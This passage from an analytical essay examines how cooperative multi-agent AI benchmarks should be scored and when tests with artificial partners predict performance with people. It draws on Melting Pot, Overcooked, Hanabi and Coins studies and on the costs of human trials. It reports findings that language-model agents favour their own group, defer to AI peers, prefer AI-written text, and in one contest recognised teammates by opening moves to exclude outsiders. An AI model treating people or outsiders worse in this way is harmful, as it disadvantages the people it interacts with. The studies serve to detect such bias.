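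Because raw scores weren't comparable between scenarios, the organisers ranked agents with Elo ratings, which chess uses to turn wins and losses into a single number. This creates a problem when rivals share a game, because an agent may improve its relative position by lowering a rival's score as well as by raising its own.

In the first round, the co-players were background characters written by the designers. Most offered opportunities to cooperate, but some were uncooperative, to test whether agents could protect themselves. The five best submissions then played one another and a baseline called the rational agent. The rankings changed a good deal in this second round. The first-round leader, with an Elo rating of 1588, finished last of the six with 1433, behind even the baseline. The winner had been fourth in the first round. Cross-play like this makes it harder to win by studying the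 designers' characters, since contestants can't know in advance how their rivals will behave.

Smith and colleagues state that the agents and environments in these games were all simulated and that no people took part in data collection or evaluation. Even the ratings for empathy and fairness, which supplemented the main scores, came from a language model that read the agents' logs.

### Counting the outsiders' rewards

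These contests make a strong case for changing the score but a weak one for adding human co-players. The outsiders in the 2023 contest were bots, and Melting Pot's score left out the harm to them, which the organisers could have measured with little extra work from runs they already had.

This fix needs care because a high background return isn't always good. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, a bot that always defects earns 50 points over ten rounds against an agent that always cooperates, but only 10 against one that also defects. Adding the bots' rewards to the main score would therefore favour the agent that lets itself be exploited. That would conflict with the contest organisers' aim of finding agents that cooperate while remaining "not too exploitable".

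Benchmarks could avoid this by reporting the background return separately for each type of bot. A low return may show that the agents defended themselves well if the bot is an aggressor, but it is a warning sign if the bot is an altruist or an idle bystander. Evaluators would also need a baseline, such as what the same bots earn with a standard set of agents. If the orchard bot gets 10 units with the standard agents and nothing with the agents under test, the harm is 10 units.

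Evaluators could also make it harder to tell teammates from outsiders without using human players. For example, they could add bots that copy the focal agents' opening moves. An agent that spares anyone who performs the right sequence would then spare these bots too, and its returns might fall if they exploited it.

Even after these repairs, a benchmark could miss an agent that treats bots fairly but treats people worse. Background returns measure only how the outsiders who were present fared, and in an agent-only benchmark those are all programs. How serious this gap is depends on whether agents distinguish between people and programs.

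### When the outsider is a person

Recent experiments with language models have had mixed results. In one, people were treated better than other agents. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) divided 64 agents into two groups with no meaningful difference between them. Each agent then split points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns. In one version, column 7 gave both recipients 12 points, and column 4 gave 15 to one and 9 to the other. When an agent chose between a member of its own group and an outsider, the average choice was 4.17, which clearly favoured its own group. When both recipients belonged to the same group, the average was close to 7.

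The researchers then put all 64 agents in one group and told them that everyone in the other group was human. The favouritism disappeared. The average choice in the same version was 6.72, and two other versions with different trade-offs gave the same result. If this holds in richer games, a benchmark with bots as outsiders would exaggerate how badly agents treat people. Wang and colleagues attribute the change to a learned norm about people that applies only when the agent believes it is dealing with a person. The agents in this experiment were told that the other group was human, but an agent in a mixed online market might have to guess.

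The task may also overstate favouritism, because the agents were giving away points that they could not keep. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested how much this matters with 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. Agents in arbitrary groups shared points for ten rounds and then made separate one-off decisions. Among the 12 OpenAI models with a sizeable effect, a group label alone produced a median gap of about 6 points out of 10 in favour of the agent's own group when the agent could not keep any points. The gap fell to about 2 when the agent could keep them.

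Agents were influenced more by what they had seen their group do. When giving reduced the giver's own payoff, a history of favouritism added roughly 3.5 to 8 points to the gap in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, and the effect extended to strangers who had only the label. When Chen gave the models scripted histories in which groups treated each other equally, the gap almost disappeared.

Some of the newest models in the study showed almost no favouritism after ordinary play. GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 also divided them about equally. But GPT-6 Astra responded strongly to a scripted history of groups favouring their own. A short test with a fresh agent might therefore find no favouritism, even though the same agent could start excluding outsiders after seeing other agents do it. Chen's groups had names such as Blue and Gold,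 so it remains to be tested whether a history of agents favouring agents would have the same effect on how they treat people.

Agents can also exclude someone by ignoring what they say. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open-weight models questions along with answers from seven other participants, who all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when they had no information about who the others were, and 17.4% of the time when the others were labeled as AI assistants. When the others were labeled as human, the rate was 11.8%, which was not significantly different from the rate without labels.

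The models gave extra weight to AI peers but didn't clearly discount people. The rate for an arbitrary rival group was much lower, at 4.2%. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training models to defer to people may protect human opinions from being discounted, or that models already assume unlabelled participants are human. Asking the models to reason before answering cut the starting rate to 6.7% and removed most of the effects of group identity, so the effect may be small in agents that normally reason before they act.

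How a model treats people can also depend on its training and on which people it meets. *Social Priors* (2026) uses a simulated trust game, in which a player decides how much money to send to a partner who may return some of it. After ten exchanges in which the partner had reciprocated, models from an "antisocial" training condition sent $7.3 to a generic person but only $3.7 to someone described as a user of AI assistants. Models from a "prosocial" condition sent about $8.6 to both. A benchmark whose only human co-player was a generic person would have missed most of the difference between the two sets of models.

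All four experiments show that researchers can look for this kind of discrimination without recruiting anyone. They can run the same scenario twice with the same bot, call it human in one run and AI in the other, and compare the bot's rewards. The test is easy enough to repeat for every new model and for several descriptions of the person. Premise 4 therefore looks weak on the question of whether an agent treats people worse because it has been told they are people.

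Labels can't cover everything, because an agent may react to how a person behaves without being told who it is dealing with. The winning team in the 2023 contest identified outsiders from their movements alone. A language model could react to writing style. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues had language models choose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. The models tended to prefer the model-written description. The paper warns that AI systems making economic decisions could discriminate against people in general.

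Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, recalculated the results from the published counts and confirmed the main finding. For products, the five models chose GPT-4's descriptions over human ones between 77% and 95% of the time. Human judges chose them 36% of the time, so the models weren't just picking the text that people also prefer. The order of the two texts often swayed individual choices, but the experiment showed every pair in both orders. These models are now old, and choosing a product differs from sharing an orchard, so the figures may not describe how current agents treat their partners.

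Żatuchin also checked whether each model particularly preferred its own writing. The estimated advantage was 1.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero, and the data nearly ruled out an advantage above about 4 points. The models apparently shared a preference for AI-written text in general. This is worse for an agent-only benchmark than self-preference, which evaluators could detect by pairing agents from different developers. A shared preference would benefit every artificial co-player about equally, so comparing those co-players would not reveal it.

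A bot labeled "human" wouldn't reveal this bias either, since it would still write like a language model. Evaluators would need text written by people, but not necessarily live participants, since Laurito and colleagues used finished texts. In a haggling game, an evaluator could take a person's recorded opening offer, have a model rewrite it with the same price and terms, and check whether the agent responds differently to the two versions.

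Recorded words can serve as an opening offer, but they can't react to what the agent does next. A person the agent ignores might repeat the offer more forcefully, complain to the other players, walk away or give in. Each response would change how much that person loses by being excluded and whether the agent gains from it. In the 2023 contest, an agent that attacked a bot faced only the retaliation that the bot's designers had programmed.

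## Whether success with artificial partners predicts success with people

Suppose agents A and B score 200 and 160 with artificial partners, but 100 and 80 with people. A developer who relied on the scores with artificial partners would expect far too much of both agents but would still choose the better one. If the agents instead scored 100 and 120 with people, the developer would choose the worse one. Even if A outscored B with every partner, people might prefer B, perhaps because A keeps walking into them.

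Premise 3 therefore covers three questions: whether agents score about as well with people as with artificial partners, whether they rank in the same order, and whether people want them as partners. Which question matters depends on the claim. A company that promises a certain level of performance needs the scores to hold with people. Researchers who say only that their training method beats an older one need the ranking to hold. For a product that people can stop using, their preference may matter more than score or ranking.

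### Meeting in a corridor

Two players walking towards each other in a narrow corridor can pass if both step to their own left or both step to their own right. If one steps left and the other steps right, they bump into each other. One self-play run might produce an agent that always steps left, and another run an agent that always steps right. These agents would always pass their own copies but bump into each other. Practice with copies would never expose this problem, which is called a convention mismatch.

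A person who met the left-stepping agent might bump into it once, notice its habit and step left from then on. The agent never gets past the right-stepping program, but it would get past this person in nine of ten meetings, entirely because the person adapted. An agent-only benchmark can therefore overrate an agent if the test partners happen to share its habits, and underrate it if they can't adapt as a person would.

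The Overcooked kitchen called Coordination Ring is much like the corridor. Two cooks move around a narrow loop and block each other if they go in opposite directions. Carroll and colleagues noticed that agents trained only with other agents would usually move in only one direction. People had no such preference, so they often met an agent head-on, and the collisions continued until the person gave way.

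### How far the score falls

Those observations come from a 2019 experiment by Carroll and colleagues. Some of the agents had trained only with other agents, either in self-play or in a population, while others had trained with a behavioural clone of human players. The researchers tested them all with a second clone, built from a separate set of human games, and then with 60 people. Each person played all five kitchens with one type of agent.

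When paired with the clone, the agents that had trained only with other agents did far worse than with copies of themselves. They struggled to match even an agent that simply imitated human play. The agent that had trained with a clone did much better. When paired with people, it led in three kitchens and roughly tied with its best rival in the other two. It still ranked first overall, but its lead was smaller than in simulation.

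Carroll and colleagues guess that people narrowed the gap by adapting. In the smallest kitchen, a self-play agent carrying soup always took the same route to the serving counter, even when the person was in the way. People could learn this and stay out of the way, but the clone couldn't learn during a game. If the guess is right, testing with the clone exaggerated how badly self-play agents do with people. The human score is also a flawed measure of the agent, because it partly reflects the person's effort to work around it.

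An agent in the corridor could fail with every right-stepping program and still get by with people. This complicates a common argument for testing with artificial partners. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) reason that if agents from different training runs can't coordinate with each other, they are unlikely to succeed with other strangers, let alone with people. That is still a sensible default. But agents that do coordinate across runs may also fail with people, because they might all share a habit that people lack.

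### Unfamiliar situations

An agent can also fail with a new partner when their habits don't conflict. Gessler and colleagues illustrate this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights one of several numbered lamps. The number is always odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob can answer correctly without prior agreement. Yet self-play agents failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned how to respond to only the few lamps that his own Alice usually lit.

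To find out how much of the trouble in Overcooked was of this kind, the researchers trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and ten with more varied starting points. At intervals, they paired up the agents in the second group, saved every tenth situation from those games, and used the saved situations to start new rounds of self-play. The agents saw the situations that strangers get into but never trained with a stranger. These are the average scores for the three kitchens where ordinary self-play agents had trouble with partners from other runs:

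| Kitchen | Ordinary, with own copy | Ordinary, with other runs | Varied starts, with own copy | Varied starts, with other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In Forced Coordination, where a counter separates the cooks, the gap between scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners almost disappeared. In the other two kitchens, scores with unfamiliar partners more than doubled. Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage of possible situations causes most of the failures, and that Overcooked is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. The conclusion is a little too strong for Coordination Ring, where the gap fell only from 118 to 71. The choice between moving clockwise and anticlockwise may explain some of the remaining gap.

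When human players left plates on several counters, the published Overcooked agents sometimes stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. The cause of such failures matters for a testing requirement, even if it hardly matters to the human player. If an agent fails because it has never seen a plate on that counter, its developer can find and fix the problem by testing it with artificial partners alone. Much of the early evidence that self-play agents can't work with people may partly reflect this simpler weakness.

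OvercookedV2, the replacement game, is harder to solve by training agents on more situations. Each cook sees only nearby squares, and sometimes only one can see which recipe the customer wants. To share this information, self-play agents develop private signals, such as putting a particular ingredient on the middle counter. In one kitchen, they averaged 194 points with their own copies and −30 with agents from other training runs (wrong deliveries lose points). Training from varied starting points raised the second average only to −12. These results come from pairs of programs, and it is not yet known whether scores in the new game predict scores with people any better.

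### Whether the ranking holds

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) reported the most encouraging early result, using Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), a way to train an agent for partners it has never met. Researchers first train 32 self-play agents from different random starting points and save each one at three stages: untrained, about halfway to its final score, and fully trained. They then train a new agent to do as well as it can with all 96 saved partners. Partners from different runs have different habits, like the left-steppers and right-steppers, and the earlier versions stand in for beginners. The saved partners are frozen and no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

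The researchers compared FCP with self-play, a population of agents that trained together, and an agent trained with a clone of human play. They tested all four with a human proxy, which was also a clone of human play, with 60 self-play agents of varying skill, and with untrained agents. FCP did best with all three kinds of partner. Without the early versions in its training, its average deliveries fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with the human proxy and from 8.6 to 1.0 with untrained partners.

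Next, 114 people each played 20 one-minute episodes with various agents in various kitchens. FCP again delivered the most soups, and the version trained without beginners again did much worse. The tests with artificial partners had correctly predicted the best method and the importance of training it with beginners.

A newer experiment, which compared more methods, also found that the method that did best with artificial partners did best with people. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* introduces a method that trains partners to avoid randomly chosen situations in the game. For example, a partner that loses points for going near a certain spot has to find another route, and the agent learns to work around its detours. The paper compares this method with six others, including FCP. In Counter Circuit, the new agents averaged 168 points with agents from other runs of the same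 method, while the next best method averaged 107. The researchers then had 40 people play with all seven methods in all five standard kitchens, without telling them which was which. The new method came first in every kitchen, both with the human proxy and with people. Scores with people were generally lower than scores between programs. The researchers attributed this to differences in the players' experience of Overcooked.

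In another recent comparison, the leading method kept only part of its lead. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, describe GOAT, which searches for the partners an agent handles worst. An obvious danger is that it will find saboteurs with whom nobody could cooperate. GOAT avoids this by looking for high *regret*, which is

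V(p, p) − V(p, c)

Here V(p, p) is partner p's score with its own copy, and V(p, c) is its score with c, the agent in training. If a partner scores 200 with its copy and 80 with the agent, the regret is 120, and the agent clearly has something to learn. A partner that stands in a corner scores zero with its own copy, so its regret can't rise above zero and the search doesn't favor it.

GOAT beat four rival methods in both kitchens tested when paired with a human proxy. Chaudhary and colleagues then recruited 40 people, who each played one round with each of six agents. In Counter Circuit, GOAT did not differ significantly from the previous best method, GAMMA, or from an older one, MEP. In a harder kitchen, where cooks can make onion or tomato soup, it scored 38% higher than the previous best. One reported p-value is below 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which is hard to believe with so few games, so the 38% is more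 informative than the significance tests.

Chaudhary and colleagues suspect that the best methods tied in Counter Circuit because they were all close to the maximum score. The state-blocking experiment casts some doubt on this explanation, because its agents did better with people in that kitchen than versions of both GAMMA and MEP. The methods may instead have tied because people compensated for the weaker agents, as they may have done in 2019.

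The agreement about first place may also partly reflect selective publication. Each of these comparisons comes from researchers introducing the winning method. A new method that won with artificial partners but lost with human partners would make a less attractive paper, so such results may be less likely to appear. Someone choosing between the second and third agents on a leaderboard also needs to know whether the rest of the order holds.

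Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, had no new agent of their own to promote. They took four existing ones, named after their training methods, and tested them with a human proxy and with people. They recruited 36 students, of whom 31 took part in the final study. These are the average rewards:

| Agent | Counter Circuit, proxy | Counter Circuit, people | Forced Coordination, proxy | Forced Coordination, people |
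|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 100 | 76 | 200 | 57 |
| MEP | 140 | 50 | 180 | 44 |
| HSP | 160 | 41 | 180 | 61 |
| FCP | 100 | 23 | 120 | 35 |

In Counter Circuit, HSP ranked first with the proxy but third with people, while COLE rose from joint last to first. The proxy ranked one agent above the other in five of the six pairs among the four agents, and the order reversed with people in three of those five. In Forced Coordination, only one pair reversed, and its two agents had similar scores.

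The sample is small and the averages have no margins of error, so some of these reversals could be due to chance. Games with people may also have differed in length from simulated ones, which would make the raw drop in reward misleading. But that wouldn't easily explain why COLE lost a quarter of its reward in Counter Circuit while HSP lost three quarters. A developer who used the proxy to choose an agent for that kitchen would have picked HSP, which earned little more than half as much with people as COLE did.

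### How much cooperation is behind a score

Biswas and colleagues also asked whether the teams were cooperating at all. In Counter Circuit, one cook can make soup and earn the team's reward while the other does nothing, but in Forced Coordination neither cook can make soup alone.

An *interdependence* occurs when one player's action creates the conditions for the other's, such as when a person puts an onion on the counter and the agent picks it up. This interdependence is constructive if the onion ends up in a delivered soup and the players haven't just passed it back and forth. Teams with more constructive interdependences also earned more reward where cooperation was necessary, with a correlation of 0.81, but the correlation was only 0.19 where cooperation was optional.

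In Counter Circuit, people began more than half of the interdependences, for example by putting something where the agent could use it. The agents failed to respond to 70% to 98% of these attempts. COLE teams earned the highest reward in this kitchen but averaged fewer than two constructive interdependences, compared with about 11 in Forced Coordination.

The measure counts only objects that change hands, so it misses other forms of cooperation, such as staying out of someone's way. Two cooks who agree to work at opposite ends of the kitchen may be cooperating well with few handovers. The measure is still useful because it showed that people were offering help the agents didn't use, which the reward didn't reflect.

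Biswas and colleagues found this failure without human players, using a simple program that kept putting onions on the counter for the agent to use. HSP and FCP never responded constructively, and their teams earned nothing. COLE ignored 89% of the offers and MEP 76%. A benchmark could include a partner like this with very little effort, and it would have revealed HSP's weakness, which did not show up in tests with the human proxy. But someone first has to realise that people will try passing onions, and watching people play is a good way to learn that.

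### Whom people want as a partner

In the 2021 FCP experiment, participants said after every two episodes which of their last two partners they preferred. Strouse and colleagues found that the clone-trained and population-trained agents delivered similar numbers of soups with people, but people clearly preferred the clone-trained one. FCP delivered far more soups than the clone-trained agent, but people's preference for it only just reached statistical significance. Someone looking only at the scores would have missed the first preference and overestimated the second.

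Participants' comments and the recorded games give some idea of what participants liked in a partner. Several complained about partners that got stuck until someone moved out of the way. In most kitchens, FCP spent more of its time moving than the other agents did, which suggests it got stuck less often. It also used both cooking pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

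Score and preference had conflicted more sharply in Hanabi research. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that learned agents slightly outperformed rule-based ones, but that people still considered the rule-based agents better teammates. Designers had built those agents around the conventions that people use, so their hints were probably easier to understand. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) make the similar point that people can strongly prefer one of two agents that achieve the same results. Their evidence includes a 2021 Hanabi experiment by Siu and colleagues.

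More recent work tries to make preference easier to measure or predict. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) used games of Hanabi to develop questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems. In these games, 94 people played with another person, with a rule-based agent derived from human play, and with a learned agent that had trained with the rule-based one. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) paired publicly available Hanabi agents with one another, calculated a range of measures for each, and then chose some of the agents to play with people. If a measure from games between agents reliably predicted people's preferences for new agents, it would seriously challenge premise 4.

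In the newer Overcooked experiments, ratings mostly followed performance. The state-blocking agents had the highest scores with people, the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest ratings for coordinating well. GOAT's ratings followed its performance less closely. In the harder kitchen, where it had a large lead, people found it more adaptable than its rivals but about as frustrating.

### Preference when interests conflict

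McKee and colleagues studied preference in Coins, a mixed-motive game for two players. Coins in each player's colour appear around a room, and either player can take any of them for 1 point. When a player takes a coin of the other's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Both do best if each collects only their own colour, but a player always gains in the short term by taking every coin within reach.

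The researchers trained selfish agents, which were rewarded only for their own points, and prosocial agents, which were also rewarded for the other player's. They made a clumsy version of each by replacing half of its actions with random ones. Across three studies, 501 people played with these agents and, after each episode, rated their partner's warmth (how well-intentioned it seemed) and competence, two scales that psychologists use for first impressions.

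People preferred both prosocial agents to both selfish ones. The scoring method discussed earlier would tend to rank the selfish agents higher. Suppose one agent takes ten coins of its own colour and ten of its partner's. It earns 20 points and its partner loses 20. An agent that takes only its own ten coins earns 10 points, and its partner loses none. The first agent ranks higher if the benchmark counts only the agent's points and the partner doesn't retaliate.

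In Melting Pot's terms, the person's own points are a background return. These points helped predict preference, which supports the case for reporting them, but people's impressions of the agent predicted it better. The third study is the most convincing because it recorded a choice as well as an opinion. After one episode, 301 participants could play the next one with the same agent or alone. On a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, a model using the person's points scored 0.10 and one using their impressions scored 0.24, so even the better model left most of the variation unexplained. Each extra point of perceived warmth roughly doubled the odds of staying with the agent.

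In the first two studies, people surprisingly liked an agent less the more competent it seemed, and they preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the skilful selfish one. A plausible reason is that a skilful selfish partner is better at taking their coins. In the third study, competence had no clear effect on whether people stayed.

Some participants said they felt guilty about taking coins from a generous agent. One was so angry with a selfish agent that they wanted to erase it from the game. A bot playing in a participant's place could record the same losses, but it wouldn't have an opinion about them unless its designer programmed it to.

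### Where the studies agree

The studies with human players give different answers to the three questions.

| Study | Does the score carry over? | Does the ranking carry over? | Does preference follow the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues, 2019 | Roughly; the clone exaggerated the differences | Yes at the top, with some ties | Not compared |
| Strouse and colleagues, 2021 | Not comparable, because game lengths differed | Yes for first place | Mostly, but not for two agents with similar scores |
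| McKee and colleagues, 2022 | Not compared | Not compared | Partly; perceived warmth was a better guide |
| Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025 | Not compared directly | Yes in the harder kitchen; a tie at the top in the other | Partly |
| Biswas and colleagues, 2025 | No | Mostly in one kitchen, not in the other | Not compared |
| *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, 2026 | No; scores with people were generally lower | Yes for first place in all five kitchens | Yes for first place |

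Tests with artificial partners seem fairly good for identifying the strongest new training method in Overcooked, at least when its inventors run the comparison. They are less reliable for ranking the other agents, and there is little reason to treat their scores as forecasts of scores with people. Under the claims rule, researchers could therefore reasonably publish "our agent scores 168 with unfamiliar agents", but they would still need tests with people to claim "our agent works well with people".

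Five of the six studies in the table used Overcooked, where the players share every reward. McKee and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most research on people playing with agents trained by deep reinforcement learning used such games. Their own study had more participants than the other five combined, but it tested only four agents in one game, Coins. Coins has just two players, so a group can't form and shut someone out. The study shows how people feel about a selfish partner, but it doesn't show what happens when several agents cooperate against a person.

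The Overcooked results can't fill this gap, because adapting has different consequences when interests conflict. In Overcooked, a person who learns to step around a stubborn agent raises the score they share. If two agents are driving a person out of a shared orchard, the person might retaliate, which would lower the agents' score, or give up and leave them the fruit, which would raise it. Tests with artificial partners could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well such agents would do with people. One way to find out would be to rerun the hand-written entries from the 2023 Melting Pot contest with people in place of the bots. A person might notice and copy the opening moves that the winning team's agents used to recognise one another.

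## What human testing costs and how noisy it is

Rerunning the 2023 contest with people would be slow and expensive. Dizdarević and colleagues built their Hanabi proxies to avoid the cost of human evaluations, which they describe as difficult to reproduce. Kulveit and colleagues want far more testing with people, but accept that approval, recruitment and coordination would slow research down. Published studies report enough detail to estimate roughly what most of this would cost.

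### Before anyone plays

The first step is usually ethics review, in which a committee checks the risks to participants. DeepMind's committee reviewed the Fictitious Co-Play study by Strouse and colleagues and judged the risk minimal. The Coins studies by McKee and colleagues went through both that committee and Princeton University's. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) report in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* that DeepMind runs its committee in-house but fills it with outside academics. A start-up without its own committee has to find one elsewhere.

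One approval can apparently cover several experiments. McKee and colleagues cite a DeepMind protocol number that also appears in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, a later study in which an AI system advised groups of 16 people on which connections to make or break.

Next, someone has to build a version of the game that people can play. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes one for Overcooked. The participant's browser displays the kitchen and sends each key press to a server. At every frame, the server works out the agent's move, updates the kitchen and sends it back. Li and colleagues released the platform so that other researchers could adapt it by editing configuration files. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) still built its own web interface.

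Some games also need new settings. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021), groups of five people played Clean Up, the river-cleaning game from the 2023 contest. People and agents react at different speeds, so the researchers had to adjust the game to preserve the conflict between cleaning and picking apples. Among other changes, they raised the maximum chance of an apple growing back from 0.03 to 0.067 per time step, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Participants also needed six tutorials.

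### Recruitment and pay

Li and colleagues recruited 148 students from Shanghai Jiao Tong University to test COLE, one of the Overcooked agents that Biswas and colleagues later compared. They analysed the answers of 130 students, after discarding questionnaires with problems such as missing answers or zeros for everything. Each student received 50 yuan (about $7) for 15 to 20 minutes, plus 5 yuan for every kitchen in which they reached a target. With five kitchens, total pay for the 130 students was between 6,500 and 9,750 yuan (roughly $900 to $1,400).

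Many other studies recruit through Prolific, which sets a minimum of $8 an hour and recommends at least $12 (*What is your pricing?*). It adds a fee of one third of participants' pay for universities and non-profits, and about 43% for businesses. An hour at the recommended rate therefore costs a university $16, before any tax on the fee. Strouse and colleagues paid 114 people an average of $10.74, or about $1,220 in total. With today's business fee, the same study would cost about $1,750.

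Pay has been similar in experiments with several people per game. In *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms* (2026), pairs solved a problem together. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), three people and a bot decided how much to pay into a shared fund.

| Study | People in each game | Pay per person | Time | Approximate hourly rate |
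|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strouse and colleagues | 1 | $10.74 | 31 minutes | $21 |
| Li and colleagues | 1 | 50–75 yuan | 15–20 minutes | 150–300 yuan |
| *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms* | 2 | $4.51–$4.68 | 20–22 minutes | $13–$14 |
| Mutzner and colleagues | 3 | £2.54 | 17 minutes | £9 |
| *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* | 16 | $11.79 | 26.5 minutes | $27 |

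Longer or more demanding sessions cost more. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) offered each member of a live three-person group a base payment of $15 for three tasks with an AI facilitator. The Clean Up laboratory study paid an average of £30.85.

### Lost sessions and games for 16

If someone playing alone with an agent leaves, the researchers lose one session, and Prolific doesn't charge for participants who withdraw or run out of time. Live groups are more easily disrupted. Mutzner and colleagues ended the game for everyone if anyone dropped out, and 246 of the 310 people who began finished the ten rounds, a loss of 21%. The remaining players in an abandoned game still received the fixed part of their pay.

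Waiting also costs money. In the experiment with pairs, someone who couldn't be matched with a partner in time received $3.00, about two thirds of what people earned for completing the task. In the laboratory, one faulty computer spoiled a ten-person session of the Clean Up study, and the researchers paid everyone and ran another session.

Another option is to continue without the missing players. *Flexible social inference facilitates targeted social learning when rewards are not observable* (2022) did this in an online game. Of the 738 people who started, 56 left during the first half. In the study with groups of 16, the researchers removed people who took too long to respond, and groups finished with 14.6 members on average. Losing players may be acceptable when studying human groups, but a benchmark scenario designed for 16 players is a different test with 14.

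Melting Pot's visitor mode would be especially hard to run with people because its bots outnumber the agents under test. In the 16-player berry game, replacing the bots would take 9 to 15 people, all online at once. The loss in Mutzner and colleagues' groups of three is consistent with each person having about a 7% chance of leaving. At that rate, only about 31% of games with 15 people would finish with everyone still there.

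Each new agent incurs these costs again, except for the interface and perhaps the ethics approval. Suppose each of the 23 teams in the 2023 contest had one entry, which played a single two-minute episode in each of the 51 held-out scenarios. Filling one seat per scenario with a person would take 39 hours, or about $630 at the university price. Many of the scenarios would have several human seats, and a single episode would provide very little evidence about an entry.

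### Why the scores vary

People differ in skill. Of Li and colleagues' 130 participants, 70 had never played the commercial version of Overcooked and 7 considered themselves experts. An agent that was paired by chance with several of the experts could look better than it was.

People also improve as they play. Li and colleagues gave everyone the kitchens in the same order, so participants had more practice by the fifth kitchen than in the first, and the researchers didn't compare scores between kitchens. Within each kitchen, they randomised which of two agents a participant met first. If practice adds 10 points to the second game and agent B always comes second, B's score is 10 points too high relative to A's. Random order removes this bias on average, though practice still adds to the variation in scores. The state-blocking study balanced the order across participants, which leaves less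 to chance.

Balancing the order of agents can't stop the first from changing how someone plays with the second. In Coordination Ring, Li and colleagues found that people did slightly better with an agent called MEP than with one called COLE. MEP always moved anticlockwise, so people could easily adapt to it, while COLE varied its route. Someone who had just got used to MEP might collide with COLE more often than a newcomer would.

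The pool of participants can also change between studies. The 2022 online game recruited its players on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. According to Mechanical Turk's *Pricing* page, the service closed permanently on September 30, 2026, so nobody can test a new agent with people from that pool.

The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* cites a 2023 finding that up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers were using AI for their tasks. Overcooked moves too fast for most people to consult a chatbot, but a participant in a written negotiation could easily paste in a chatbot's replies, and the agent being tested would then be playing partly with a language model.

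Researchers can check for such changes by including an agent from an earlier study in every new one. The agent stays the same, so if its score rises by 10 points between studies, the participants or the procedure must have changed.

### How many people a comparison needs

The number of participants depends on how large a difference the researchers want to detect. Let σ be the standard deviation of scores among people who play with the same agent, and let d be the true difference between two agents divided by σ. If different people play with each agent, the number needed per agent is approximately

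n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference between two equally good agents to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size d.

A study needs fewer people if everyone plays with both agents. A skilled player tends to score well with each, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of the variation due to skill. The last column assumes that a person's two scores have a correlation of 0.5.

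| Difference between the agents | Different people for each agent | Same people for both agents |
|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation | 63 per agent, 126 in total | 32 in total |
| A fifth of a standard deviation | 392 per agent, 784 in total | 196 in total |

If 15 minutes of play with each agent is enough, detecting the smaller difference costs a university about $3,140 with separate participants and $1,570 with shared ones.

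Li and colleagues had each participant play with COLE and one of four rival agents, which left about 32 people per comparison. By this calculation, the study could reliably detect differences of about half a standard deviation but would often miss smaller ones. On a scale where values closer to 1 mean a stronger preference for COLE, participants' preference averaged 0.88 when the rival was a self-play agent and 0.68 when it was MEP. No one played with more than one rival, so any comparison between rivals is also a comparison between different groups of people.

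A leaderboard of 23 entries involves many more comparisons, 253 pairs in all (23 × 22 / 2). Each entry's scores can be reused in its 22 comparisons, so the pairs don't need separate experiments. But if all the entries were equally good, a 5% false-positive rate would still produce about 13 false differences. A simple correction divides the 5% by 253, which raises the number of people needed to detect a difference of half a standard deviation from 63 to about 167 per entry.

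Participants also have limited time. In the state-blocking study, each person spent 35 minutes playing with seven agents in five kitchens. Playing with 23 agents at the same pace would take 115 minutes, not counting instructions or questions, so each person would have to play with only some of them.

In large games, the number of independent games matters more than the number of people, because players in the same game affect one another's results. The study of 16-person groups had 1,392 participants but only 87 groups. Testing one agent in 63 separate games with 15 people each would take 945 people and cost about $11,100 before fees at that study's average pay. Having each group play with several agents would reduce the cost, but participants would have to stay longer.

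### When a small human test beats a proxy

Playing a million games with a human proxy removes nearly all the noise from the average score, but not the bias caused by the proxy behaving differently from people.

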